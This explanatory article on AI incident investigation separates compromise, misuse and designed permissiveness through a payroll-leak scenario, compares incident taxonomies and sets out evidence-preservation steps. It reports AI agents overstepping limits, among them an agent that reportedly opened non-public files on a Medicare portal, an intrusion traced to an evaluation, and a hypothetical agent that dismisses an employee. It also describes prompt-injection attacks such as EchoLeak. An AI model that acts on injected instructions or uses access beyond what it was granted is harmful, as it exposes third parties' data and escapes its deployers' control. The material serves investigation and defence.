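# Telling compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness apart in AI incident analysis

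## What compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness mean

AI incident analysis is the investigation of how an AI system came to cause harm. It takes its methods from accident investigation and computer security, and its findings affect what a company repairs, who pays for the damage and what regulators ask for afterwards. The field is young and has not yet agreed on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use, which differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of someone's rights, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses.

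Under either definition, an investigator has to weigh three explanations. In compromise, someone broke into the system. In misuse, an authorized user used it for a purpose that its makers or operators forbid. In designed permissiveness, the system did something that its makers or operators had chosen to allow. The damage can look identical in all three.

### One payroll file, four stories

A company gives its office staff an AI assistant that can read the company mailbox, search the shared folders and send email with attachments. The assistant sends the March payroll file, which contains everyone's salary and bank details, to an address outside the company.

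The assistant is an *AI agent*, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines as an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. It is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. To do anything else, the model needs *tools*, which are functions that the surrounding software lets it call. This assistant's tools are a mail search, a file search and a send command. A *permission* lets a particular account read, change or send a particular thing. The *activity log* records the system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and reasoning text, which is what the model writes while working towards an action.

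The *developer* is the firm that built the assistant, the *deployer* is the company that put it into service, and the *user* is the employee who gives it tasks. The people whose salaries are in the file may be none of the three, though they bear most of the harm.

In the first version of the story, an outsider had sent the mailbox an email with text meant to make the assistant send the file. This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material that an AI system reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. It counts as *compromise* even though the outsider didn't need to steal a password, because compromise covers any case where an unauthorised party gains control of a system, its credentials or the instructions it follows. Researchers demonstrated a real attack of this kind, called EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Ezell and colleagues recount that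 a malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

In the second version, an employee who was leaving for a competitor told the assistant to send the file to a private address. This is *misuse*, in which a person with legitimate access uses the system for a purpose its developer or deployer forbids.

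In the third case, the company had set the assistant to answer requests for documents without involving staff, and had not limited which files could go to which addresses. A former contractor asked for the payroll file and got it. This is *designed permissiveness*, in which the harmful action is within what the developer or deployer chose to allow. Leaving a factory default in place counts as choosing, because somebody at the developer picked the default and somebody at the company switched the feature on, even though probably nobody at the company decided to give out salaries.

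The third version resembles *misconfiguration*, in which the settings depart from what the operators intended. This would have happened if the company had meant to open only the invoices folder and an administrator had ticked the wrong box. The settings screen would look the same in both cases, so only evidence of what the company had meant to do, such as a design document or an approval email, can distinguish them.

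In the fourth version, an employee asked the assistant to send an invoice to a supplier, and it attached the payroll file instead. This is *agent overreach*, in which an agent takes a harmful step that no person asked for, using access it was given or obtained itself. The term is strong for a wrong attachment because the category covers both clumsy errors and the much more alarming case of an agent that seeks access nobody gave it.

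### Three senses of "allowed"

Whether the assistant was allowed to send the payroll file depends on what "allowed" means. It can mean that the software did not block the action, that a contract, usage policy or staff handbook permitted it, or that the people affected would have expected it.

Sending the file was technically possible in all four versions. The departing employee broke the handbook's rules, while the former contractor and the company's own settings broke none. The staff did not expect their bank details to leave the company in any version. A company spokesman who says after the third version that "the system operated as permitted" is correct if "permitted" means technically possible or within the rules, but he misleads the staff, who care about whether the system did what they expected.

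Investigators can guard against this slide with a *permission baseline*, a dated record of what the system could technically do, what its rules allowed and what its users were told. What users were told only partly shows what everyone affected expected, since the people named in the file may never have read anything about the assistant.

Even the technical sense needs care, because the assistant and the person using it may hold different permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example much like the payroll case. An employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee is not permitted to use the HR database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent uses its own permissions to answer, the employee gets data they could not have opened directly. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*, meaning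 a program that has more authority than the person giving it orders and uses that authority on the person's behalf.

The paper treats the episode as an authorisation failure, on the principle that the assistant should have acted with the employee's permissions. That seems right but incomplete, because *R* has no entry for what the employee knew. An employee who knew that salaries were off limits and used the assistant to get round the restriction misused it. If the employee assumed that the assistant would only hand over what staff may see, there was no misuse, and the explanation lies with whoever gave the assistant its permissions.

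### Why several labels can hold at once

Compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness are closer to answers to different questions (who acted, with what intent, and what the system permitted) than to rival answers to one question.

| Version | Who set the sending in motion | What that person wanted | Could the assistant send any file to any address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email | An outsider with no right to give it orders | To obtain the file | Yes |
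| Employee's order | An employee with legitimate access | To take the file out against the rules | Yes |
| Open settings | A former contractor, asking openly | To obtain the file | Yes, as the company had chosen |
| Wrong attachment | An employee with legitimate access | To send an invoice | Yes |

The last column barely changes because the assistant's broad sending rights were a *contributing factor* in every version, a condition that helped produce the incident whether or not it would have been enough alone. A block on unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the first two versions and probably the third. It would not have stopped the fourth, where the supplier's address was legitimate and only a limit on the file itself would have helped.

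The label "designed permissiveness" should apply only where the developer or deployer chose to permit something that contributed to the harm. Every harmful action a system carries out was technically possible for it, so a label based on technical possibility alone would apply to every incident and could not help explain any of them. Suppose that in the first version the company had chosen to let the assistant send any file anywhere, but had not chosen to let strangers direct it. An outsider compromised the assistant's instructions, and the company's permissive design allowed that compromise to cause a leak. Reporting only the compromise or only the permissive design would be a *misattribution*, which means naming the wrong cause, or naming only one cause when several were needed.

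Ezell and colleagues reach a similar view from accident investigation, which treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. In their reading, EchoLeak had at least three causes. The software around Copilot's model neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output. An attacker's email supplied the instructions. And the model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway; the public record does not show which. They also list excessive tool access, meaning more tools or privileges than a task requires, as a separate factor, since an attacker who gets control of an agent can do whatever the agent can do. Formal classification schemes make similar distinctions, and Sidhu and colleagues note that a database can use several schemes at once because they are used to answer different questions.

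### Why AI blurs lines that ordinary software keeps clearer

Investigators of ordinary computer systems have long had to distinguish between break-ins by outsiders, abuse by dishonest staff, and careless settings. Two features of AI agents make this harder.

Instructions and data reach a language model as the same kind of input. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains this by comparison with an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database engine cannot interpret anything in the data as a command.

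A language model has no such separation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's computation as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the outside data and ‖ joins two strings end to end. For the payroll assistant, *p* might be an instruction to deal with the day's mail, and *d* the text of an email from a stranger. The model receives both as one string and predicts what should come next. Developers can put markers around the stranger's text and train the model to give it less weight, and David C grants that such measures make an attack harder. But they add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, which is why David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

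This affects the choice of label. After a database attack, an investigator can usually point to the defect that let data run as a command. After the payroll leak, there may be no such defect, because the company installed the assistant to read email and act on it. The outsider in the first version and the contractor in the third both request a file by email and receive it. The two cases differ in whether the company had delegated the job of granting such requests to the assistant.

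*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes pairs of emails that shared the same professional body and differed in one clause. Classifiers built to detect prompt injection could tell the two apart at a rate close to chance. Some of the emails claimed an authorisation that the user had not given, and nobody can detect that without also seeing the user's own instructions.

David C's advice bears on how much responsibility the deployer has for an incident. The article suggests that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, so an assistant should not have privileged tools while it reads mail from strangers. A company that gives an email-reading assistant unrestricted access to its files has gone against published advice on a known risk. It would be odd to describe the resulting leak either purely as something an attacker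 did to the company or as an attack the company had permitted.

The other feature is that an agent chooses its own steps and takes them with valid credentials. A conventional payroll program follows a sequence that a programmer wrote, so a departure from it stands out. An agent told to "sort out the supplier's query" puts together its own sequence, perhaps a different one each time, and there may be no written sequence to compare it with. In all four versions, the file server records the assistant's account, properly logged in, opening a file it had permission to open. A search for stolen passwords or strange accounts would find nothing. If the difference shows up anywhere, it is in the activity log, where the investigator can see which email the model had read and what it wrote before it acted. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process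 that produced the action.

### Whose system the label describes

A label must also apply to a named system. In the first version of the payroll story, "the AI was hacked" is true only of one company's assistant, because an outsider took control of the instructions it was following. Nobody broke into the developer's servers, and the mail provider delivered a message as it should.

The point matters more when an agent acts on other people's computers. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), the agent was carrying out a health research task at the time. This was unauthorised access to the portal, but agent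 overreach seems the natural classification for OpenAI's system, provided nobody had asked for the non-public files.

Similarly, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's AI-sharing platform, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the same event to an internal cybersecurity evaluation, though OpenAI had not authorised the break-in. People also disagreed about how to label OpenAI's side of the event. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejecting the headline word "rogue": "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The disagreement is over whether permission to pursue a task covers the steps an agent takes to finish it.

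Two American courts have ruled differently on the same shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that shops on Amazon's website for its users. The users had authorised this, but Amazon had told Perplexity in writing to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorisation, in breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out.

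On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that order aside. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

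The holding is limited to a preliminary order and the meaning of "access" on the record before the court, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Still, it shows that how the episode is classified depends heavily on who is treated as the actor. It looks like an outsider entering Amazon's systems against Amazon's wishes if the actor is Perplexity, but if the actor is the user, it looks like a customer with a valid account shopping by a method Amazon forbids, which is much closer to misuse. The court left Amazon free to pursue the second description, noting in a footnote that the ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

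## Choosing a classification scheme

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity depended on who counted as the actor. Anyone who classifies incidents has to make decisions like that repeatedly. A classification scheme, or taxonomy, settles some of them in advance by fixing which facts to record and which labels are available. Six published schemes are worth knowing for AI incidents. They were built for different purposes, and none has exactly one label each for compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness. Designed permissiveness is the hardest of the three to classify with these schemes.

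### Sorting by who meant harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, lists six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The intentional ones are:

- *harm by design*, where the developer built the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people;
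- *AI misuse*, where someone uses a system for harm against its developer's intentions;
- *attacks on AI systems*, where a cyberattack changes how the system behaves.

The unintentional ones are:

- *AI failure*, meaning an error, malfunction or bias in the system;
- *failure of human oversight*, where people working with the system don't catch or overrule a bad output;
- *integration harm*, where a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. Hoffmann's example is a Starbucks scheduling algorithm that fitted shifts to predicted customer numbers and left staff with hours that kept changing at short notice.

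Some of these labels cover more or less than their names suggest. Hoffmann classifies *jailbreaking* (writing prompts that get a model to break its own rules) as an attack. But the person doing it is often an ordinary user with a valid account, which makes it misuse under the previous section's definitions, since no unauthorised party took control of anything. Hoffmann's "misuse" covers only malicious use, so it excludes an employee who breaks the usage policy out of laziness. CSET's count of attacks and a company's own count of compromises would therefore measure different things.

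The causal taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has three fields: the main cause (AI, human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives results for 988 incidents, which a program labelled. It assigned AI as the main cause in 699 incidents and a human in 281. It labelled the outcome unintentional in 560 and intentional in 416.

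Even if every incident with a human or "other" cause was intentional, that would account for only 289 of the 416 intentional incidents, so at least 127 must combine AI as the cause with an intentional outcome. The definitions allow this because they count a case as intentional if somebody programmed an AI system to deceive. But the intent in such a case is the programmer's. An investigator choosing between misuse and permissive design needs to know whose intent it was more than any other fact, and the scheme has no field for it. The timing field helps even less, since 958 of the 988 incidents are marked "post-deployment".

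### Sorting by what went wrong

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is an attempt to infer the technical causes of incidents from public reports. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2023) note that these reports nearly always reveal what a system was for but seldom how it failed. The coder therefore begins with the system's goal, looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, infers which technology the system probably used, and from that infers what probably went wrong.

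Their worked example is a Facebook translation error. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The procedure doesn't require access to Facebook's system. The news story shows that the system's goal was translation. Earlier translation incidents and specialists' knowledge of such systems then suggest that the training data was limited and that the model had learned a bias.

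Every label carries a confidence marker. "Known" means the label almost certainly applies, and "potential" means it probably does. The coder also attaches the passage in the report that supports the label and can add a comment explaining the choice. In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% were potential. Each incident had 3.78 technical failure causes on average.

GMF covers only technical failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) points out that the database also holds incidents where nothing technical failed, including malicious deepfakes, and that GMF doesn't suit these.

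VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, comes from computer security. Verizon, the telecoms company, developed it in 2010 to record data breaches consistently, according to Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe*. Among other things, a coder records who was behind the incident and what they did, choosing from seven categories of action. Three of the seven matter most here, and VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines them closely:

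- *Hacking* is intentional access or harm, without authorisation or beyond it, by getting round a security mechanism.
- *Misuse* is the use of entrusted resources or privileges in a way their owner did not intend. Only people the organisation trusts to some degree, such as staff and partners, can commit it, and it need not be malicious.
- *Error* covers things done incorrectly or inadvertently, including misconfigurations and malfunctions.

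VERIS separates hacking from misuse by how the person got access. This works well for stolen passwords and dishonest clerks, but prompt injection is harder to place. VERIS lists SQL injection as hacking, and prompt injection seems similar, but an assistant that acts on any text it reads may have no security mechanism for the attacker to bypass. Prompt injection could also fall under the *Social* category, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology* describes as using deception, manipulation or intimidation to exploit the users of a system. This fits what the outsider's email did to the payroll assistant, except that the assistant is software and not a human user.

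Microsoft's scheme is the only one of the six made specifically for agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 ways an agent can fail, divided into security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which typically harm users or society. One of the security failures, *excessive agency*, does not require an attacker. In the paper's example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the HR system, dismisses the employee. A security label in a report that follows this taxonomy is therefore not evidence of an attacker.

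Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven modes to the 2025 taxonomy, such as *goal hijacking* and *session context contamination*. Neither version has a category for a legitimate user who uses a working agent for a forbidden purpose. The closest entry in the 2025 version is "agent action abuse", which Bryan and colleagues list as an effect of failures rather than as a failure.

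The OECD's scheme is a reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. One of the seven is how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting can tick any of six answers: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with legal frameworks. They can also explain each answer and add others.

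The list has no entry for an outside attack, so a victim of prompt injection would probably tick "intentional misuse", which includes malicious use, or write something under "other". Overreliance and misuse share a box, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool would get the same tick as someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Nobody could separate the two later unless the free text was good. The form also makes submitters state their own relation to the incident, which is more useful because a vendor and a victim may well tick different boxes.

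### The payroll file in six schemes

The table applies the published definitions to the four versions of the payroll story. Another coder might reasonably fill in some entries differently.

| Scheme | Outsider's email | Employee's order | Open settings | Wrong attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET mechanism | Attack on an AI system | AI misuse | Integration harm | AI failure |
| GMF technical failure | Unsafe Exposure or Access (potential) | Possibly none | Unsafe Exposure or Access, if a chosen setting counts as a failure | Generalization Failure (potential) |
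| MIT entity and intent | Human, intentional | Human, intentional | Human; intent depends on whose goal counts | AI, unintentional |
| OECD link to the system | Contributing factor; intentional misuse | Intentional misuse | Contributing factor; perhaps failure to comply with legal frameworks | Direct cause |
| VERIS action | Hacking, perhaps Social | Misuse | No action fits | Error |
| Microsoft failure mode | Cross-domain prompt injection | None | Excessive agency or incorrect permissions | Misinterpretation of instructions |

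CSET and VERIS clearly distinguish the outsider case from the employee case, while MIT's fields have the same values for both. Most schemes have an obvious label for the wrong-attachment case. The classifications of the open-settings case are the most hedged, for reasons that differ between schemes.

### Where designed permissiveness ends up

Designed permissiveness combines a deliberate choice with a harm that is usually unintended. A scheme that sorts incidents by intent therefore has to divide this category somewhere, and CSET's scheme divides it at three points.

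If the developer had built the payroll assistant to collect salary data for resale, the leak would be harm by design. In the story as told, it is integration harm, because the assistant worked as the company had set it up and nobody at the company wanted the file to leave. Suppose instead that the company had required a clerk to approve every outgoing email, but the approval box showed neither the recipient nor the contents. Bryan and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which the user clicks "approve" and a sensitive document goes to the wrong people. In CSET's scheme, that would be a failure of human oversight, although the clerk had no real chance to catch the mistake.

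Hoffmann reports that the American road-safety regulator found many crashes in which a driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. These crashes also count as failures of human oversight, even though the regulator partly attributed drivers' inattention to manufacturers' design choices. Permissive or careless design can fall under three of the six headings, so CSET's figures don't show how many incidents involve it.

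VERIS excludes designed permissiveness. Its definition of error leaves out anything done "intentionally or by default that later proves to be unwise or inadequate". The former contractor in the payroll story didn't hack, because they bypassed nothing, and didn't commit misuse in VERIS's sense, because the company no longer trusted them. This gap makes some sense, since VERIS describes what people did to a system, and a bad default is part of the system they found. But VERIS requires at least one action for every incident, so a security team will be tempted to enter "error: misconfiguration". That would falsely imply that the company had meant the settings to be tighter, and make the company look better than it should.

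The OECD form has a similar effect because it lists incorrect configuration under operator error. Its category for legal failures is closer to designed permissiveness, because it covers systems that work as intended but still break the law. That category would fit the payroll leak if the settings broke data-protection rules, but it would not cover a lawful permissive design.

The closest GMF label is *Unsafe Exposure or Access*, which the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists as a known failure in 47 incidents. Microsoft's taxonomy has two close labels: *incorrect permissions*, which applies when an attacker exploits an agent that has more access than its user, and *excessive agency*, which requires only that the agent's actions be poorly limited. All three labels show that the agent's access was too wide, but not who set it that wide or whether they meant to, so an investigator who uses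 these schemes should record that separately.

### What CSET's sample of 200 incidents showed

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated earlier. That set was not random, and the AI Incident Database had since grown by over half, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against a new random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. The six counts add up to more than the number of incidents because one incident can involve several mechanisms.

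In 48 incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. When a news story reports a fake nude image, outsiders usually can't tell whether somebody misused a general-purpose image generator or used an app built to make such images. Someone meant harm either way, but it is unclear whether the developer did, and therefore whether the remedy should be aimed at the developer or at users.

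It can also be hard to tell harm by design from integration harm when it is unclear whether anyone meant harm. Hoffmann notes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that placing a case on it with certainty would require knowledge of a company's internal decisions that outsiders rarely have. The rule for such cases is to assume the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

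The two doubts affect the counts differently. If *D* is the number of confirmed cases of harm by design and *r* is the number of cases that the rule moved to integration harm, the true number of cases of harm by design in the sample lies between *D* and *D* + 48 + *r*. Hoffmann does not report *r*, so the upper limit is unknown. The rule also contributes to the broader finding that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, though it's impossible to say how much. The count of 89 AI failures doesn't depend on the rule.

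The rule is reasonable for a researcher working from news stories, since the alternative is to accuse companies of intending harm without evidence. It would be a bad rule for an investigator with access to the company's files, because a company that kept no record of why it chose a setting would automatically get the milder label, which rewards poor record-keeping. It is better to write "undetermined", as Hoffmann in effect did for the 48.

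### Separating cause, event and impact

Some of the confusion comes from lists that treat "prompt injection", "data leak" and "financial loss" as alternatives, when a single incident can be all three. Banks deal with this by recording cause, event and impact separately, and *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) applies their method to AI agents. The *cause* is the weakness, failed control or outside trigger that led to the event. The *event* is what the agent observably did wrong or failed to do. The *impact* is the consequence for the business, such as a financial loss or harm to customers. An incident may have many causes and impacts, but it gets only one primary event, to prevent double counting.

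The payroll story shows why this is attractive. In all four versions, the payroll file went to an address outside the company, so the event is the same, and the impact on the staff is much the same. The versions differ only in their causes. A check that stops any outgoing file containing bank details would act on the event, whatever its cause. The causes show who has something to fix. In Politano's account, engineering and security teams own the technical causes and the business owns the events.

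Politano's event labels don't entirely follow the principle, however. An event is "unauthorized execution" if an outside adversary redirected the agent, and "autonomous policy violation" if the agent overstepped without outside manipulation. These labels depend on a cause, the presence of an adversary, so an investigator can't name the event until they have settled whether someone took control. That may take weeks and may never be certain. A neutral description ("the assistant sent the March payroll file to an outside address") can go into the record on the first day and stay there. Microsoft's list had a similar problem. Microsoft added goal hijacking in 2026 partly because the first version did not sufficiently distinguish how an attacker compromises an agent from what the attacker wants the agent to do.

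### One label or several

When event and cause are recorded separately, allowing several causes per incident has few drawbacks, and there are good reasons to do it. Hoffmann observes that people often attack AI systems in order to misuse them, and that poor model performance and poor oversight tend to occur together. Under VERIS, most incidents are likewise expected to involve several actions, often from more than one category. A coder limited to one label will tend to pick the most visible cause, such as the malicious email in the first version of the payroll case.

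A list of labels such as "attack, misuse, oversight failure" doesn't show which came first or which mattered most. Verizon is considering a way to record the sequence of events in a future version of VERIS. Until schemes can do that, the labels need a short narrative beside them, which analysts have to write using the methods for tracing causes described in a later section.

Assigning several labels to an incident also makes it easy to obscure an unwelcome one. For example, a company could list its own settings last among five contributing factors, which would be accurate but not very candid.

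For a single investigation, it seems best to keep a fuller record than any of the six schemes needs and translate it when a database or regulator requires a particular form. For the first payroll version, the record might say that the event is that the assistant sent the payroll file outside the company. One known cause is that an outsider's email contained instructions to send it. Another is that the assistant could send any file to any address, with a note of who approved that setting and when. A potential cause is that the model failed to recognise that the instructions came from a stranger. The impact is that someone outside the company has every employee's salary and bank details. A coder can fill in the CSET, OECD or VERIS labels from this record in a few minutes, but can't reconstruct the record from the labels, because "attack on an AI system" doesn't describe the settings.

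GMF's two confidence markers are worth borrowing because early labels are often wrong. Sidhu and colleagues compare how reporting forms handle causes. Under the European Commission's draft, the initial report gives only what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives definitive root causes. The OECD's form has detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's order is safer for an agent incident, because the decisive evidence may be in logs that nobody has read yet. With the OECD's form, a category chosen in the first week could become the official cause.

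### Whether two coders would agree

Comparing incidents across a database makes sense only if different people would label the same incident alike. There is little evidence on whether they would. Paeth and colleagues discuss an earlier CSET taxonomy, which sorts types of harm, and report that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining variation partly to each annotator's cultural and personal experience. Neither they nor Hoffmann, whose counts for the 200 incidents are the author's own analysis, give an agreement rate. A program assigned the MIT labels, and the page that presents them includes no comparison with human coders.

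Pittaras and McGregor argue that when annotators differ a great deal over an incident, the system and its failure are probably opaque. That may often be true, but vague definitions would produce the same disagreement, and only measurement can tell the two causes apart. If annotators disagree about most incidents under one label and few under the others, that label's definition is probably too vague.

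The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction for chance is large for common labels. Hoffmann assigned AI failure to 89 of 200 incidents, or 44.5%. Two coders who each assigned it that often at random would agree about 51% of the time (0.445² + 0.555²). If real coders agreed on 75% of cases, κ would be only about 0.49, or roughly half of the possible improvement over chance.

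An investigator with one incident can't calculate a kappa, but can still check agreement by having two people label the incident separately from the same evidence and then comparing their labels. If the labels differ, the report should record both and the reason for the difference. In the payroll case, the two people would most likely disagree about whether the open settings were deliberate or accidental, probably because a document is missing rather than because their opinions differ.

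### What databases built from news reports leave out

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on public sources, especially journalism. Hoffmann warns that it therefore over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate, and probably under-represents integration harm compared with misuse. The OECD's incident monitor, which Perset and colleagues describe, also takes its incidents from news outlets. Agreement between the two databases would therefore be weak evidence, because both may reflect the same editors' choices.

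The counts have other limitations. According to Hoffmann, most of the attacks in the AI Incident Database happened in experiments and hurt no one, so the number of attacks partly reflects how active security researchers have been. Journalists also merge events. Paeth and colleagues cite a single entry for an official investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Some harms never become incidents because they build up slowly, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships, which Hoffmann mentions.

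Reporting bias is probably worse for designed permissiveness than for any other category in these schemes. A hacker or malicious user gives reporters a culprit to write about, but a default setting that worked as intended seldom does. Even when the news covers such a case, the article is unlikely to include the internal documents that would show whether the setting was a choice or a mistake. Better reporting rules would only partly help because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, developers and deployers may lack the facts themselves, for instance if they logged too little or someone destroyed the logs.

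So a category's share of these databases is a poor starting estimate of its probability in an individual case. A company that has just lost its payroll file might notice that news-based databases contain many cases of misuse and few of permissive settings, and conclude that a dishonest employee is the likelier explanation. But those proportions mostly reflect what newspapers print. The history of the company's own settings is much better evidence, provided nobody has overwritten it.

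## Securing evidence before naming a cause

Records of what a company meant by its settings, or of what its assistant read before acting, may not last long. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, by copying a test machine's disk after each action and comparing the copies. When OpenClaw starts, or when somebody changes its logging settings, it deletes runtime log files that are more than 24 hours old. An administrator who restarts a misbehaving assistant on Monday, or turns up its logging to get a better look, may therefore delete the record of what it did on Saturday.

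So the first few hours should go on saving evidence. Naming a cause can wait.

### The first steps, in order

The investigator starts by describing the event in a sentence that contains no cause. For the payroll leak, that might be "At 14:12 on 3 April the assistant's account sent the March payroll file to an address outside the company." Words like "hacked", "abused" and "malfunctioned" imply a cause that nobody has established yet, and they influence where the team looks. A team that hears "we've been hacked" will probably pull the login records first and not check the settings page until someone has already tightened the settings. The description should also state which clock the time came from. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collects advice from 23 experts on reporting attacks on agents, warns that the parts of an agent system can run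 on clocks that disagree.

Next the investigator preserves the evidence, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adapts this old rule of computer forensics to AI. The working memory of the chips that run the model vanishes first, followed by the *context window* (the full text supplied to the model when it produced its output) and then the traffic between the agent and its tools. All of this is usually gone by the time anyone investigates, unless the company was already recording it.

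The investigator first copies the logs, the settings, the documents the assistant can search and any memory it has saved. They then compute a hash of each copy (a short string that changes if anybody alters the file) and note who made the copy and when. The developer may update or withdraw the model without notice, after which outsiders cannot test the version that acted. It is therefore worth asking on the first day which version was running, and asking the developer to keep its own records.

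Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the damage. Revoking the assistant's permission to send email is sensible, but it overwrites the setting the investigator most needs to see. Exporting the old settings first takes a minute or two, and the company can usually wait that long.

The investigator then writes down the rival explanations, preferably before reading the logs closely, because people who find one suspicious email tend to stop looking for other causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include "benign but harmful behavior" among the possible causes, in which a model works faithfully but does harm without any attack. For the payroll leak, the list would include compromise, misuse, designed permissiveness, misconfiguration and agent overreach, plus a line for causes nobody has thought of.

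The last step before analysis is to write down what each explanation predicts:

- If an outsider's email took control, the log should show the assistant reading that email shortly before it sent the file, and the email should ask for the file.
- If an employee misused the assistant, the employee's own request should ask for the file to go outside.
- If the company had chosen to permit this, someone should have made that choice, or accepted a default, before the leak.
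- If the settings were a mistake, a design document or approval email should describe narrower ones.
- If the agent overreached, the log should show an ordinary request and a send command that the request doesn't explain.

Investigators can't distinguish between explanations using a prediction they all share. For example, compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness all predict that the assistant's account opened the payroll file with a valid login.

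### What each kind of record can show

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Their table links each item to the causes it can reveal. These causes are system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the task and the text the agent read; and *cognitive errors*, their term for observable mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Most of the items also help distinguish compromise, misuse and designed permissiveness, although Ezell and colleagues don't sort causes that way.

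| Record | What it can support | What it can count against |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | Misuse, if the user asked for the forbidden act | Misuse, if a complete history holds only ordinary requests |
| Outside text the model read | Compromise, if the text asked for the act | Prompt injection, if the record is complete and has no such text |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Designed permissiveness, if the instructions invited the act | Designed permissiveness, but only weakly if the software allowed what the prompt forbade |
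| Logs of filters and approval steps | Misconfiguration, if a check that should have run did not | A failed check, if every check ran as set |
| Times, accounts and locations | Compromise, if a session began somewhere the user was not | Misuse by an employee who had no open session |
| Reasoning text | Any explanation, as a lead to check | Nothing on its own |
| Design documents and change logs | Designed permissiveness or misconfiguration, depending on what the company intended | A recent update as the cause, if nothing had changed |
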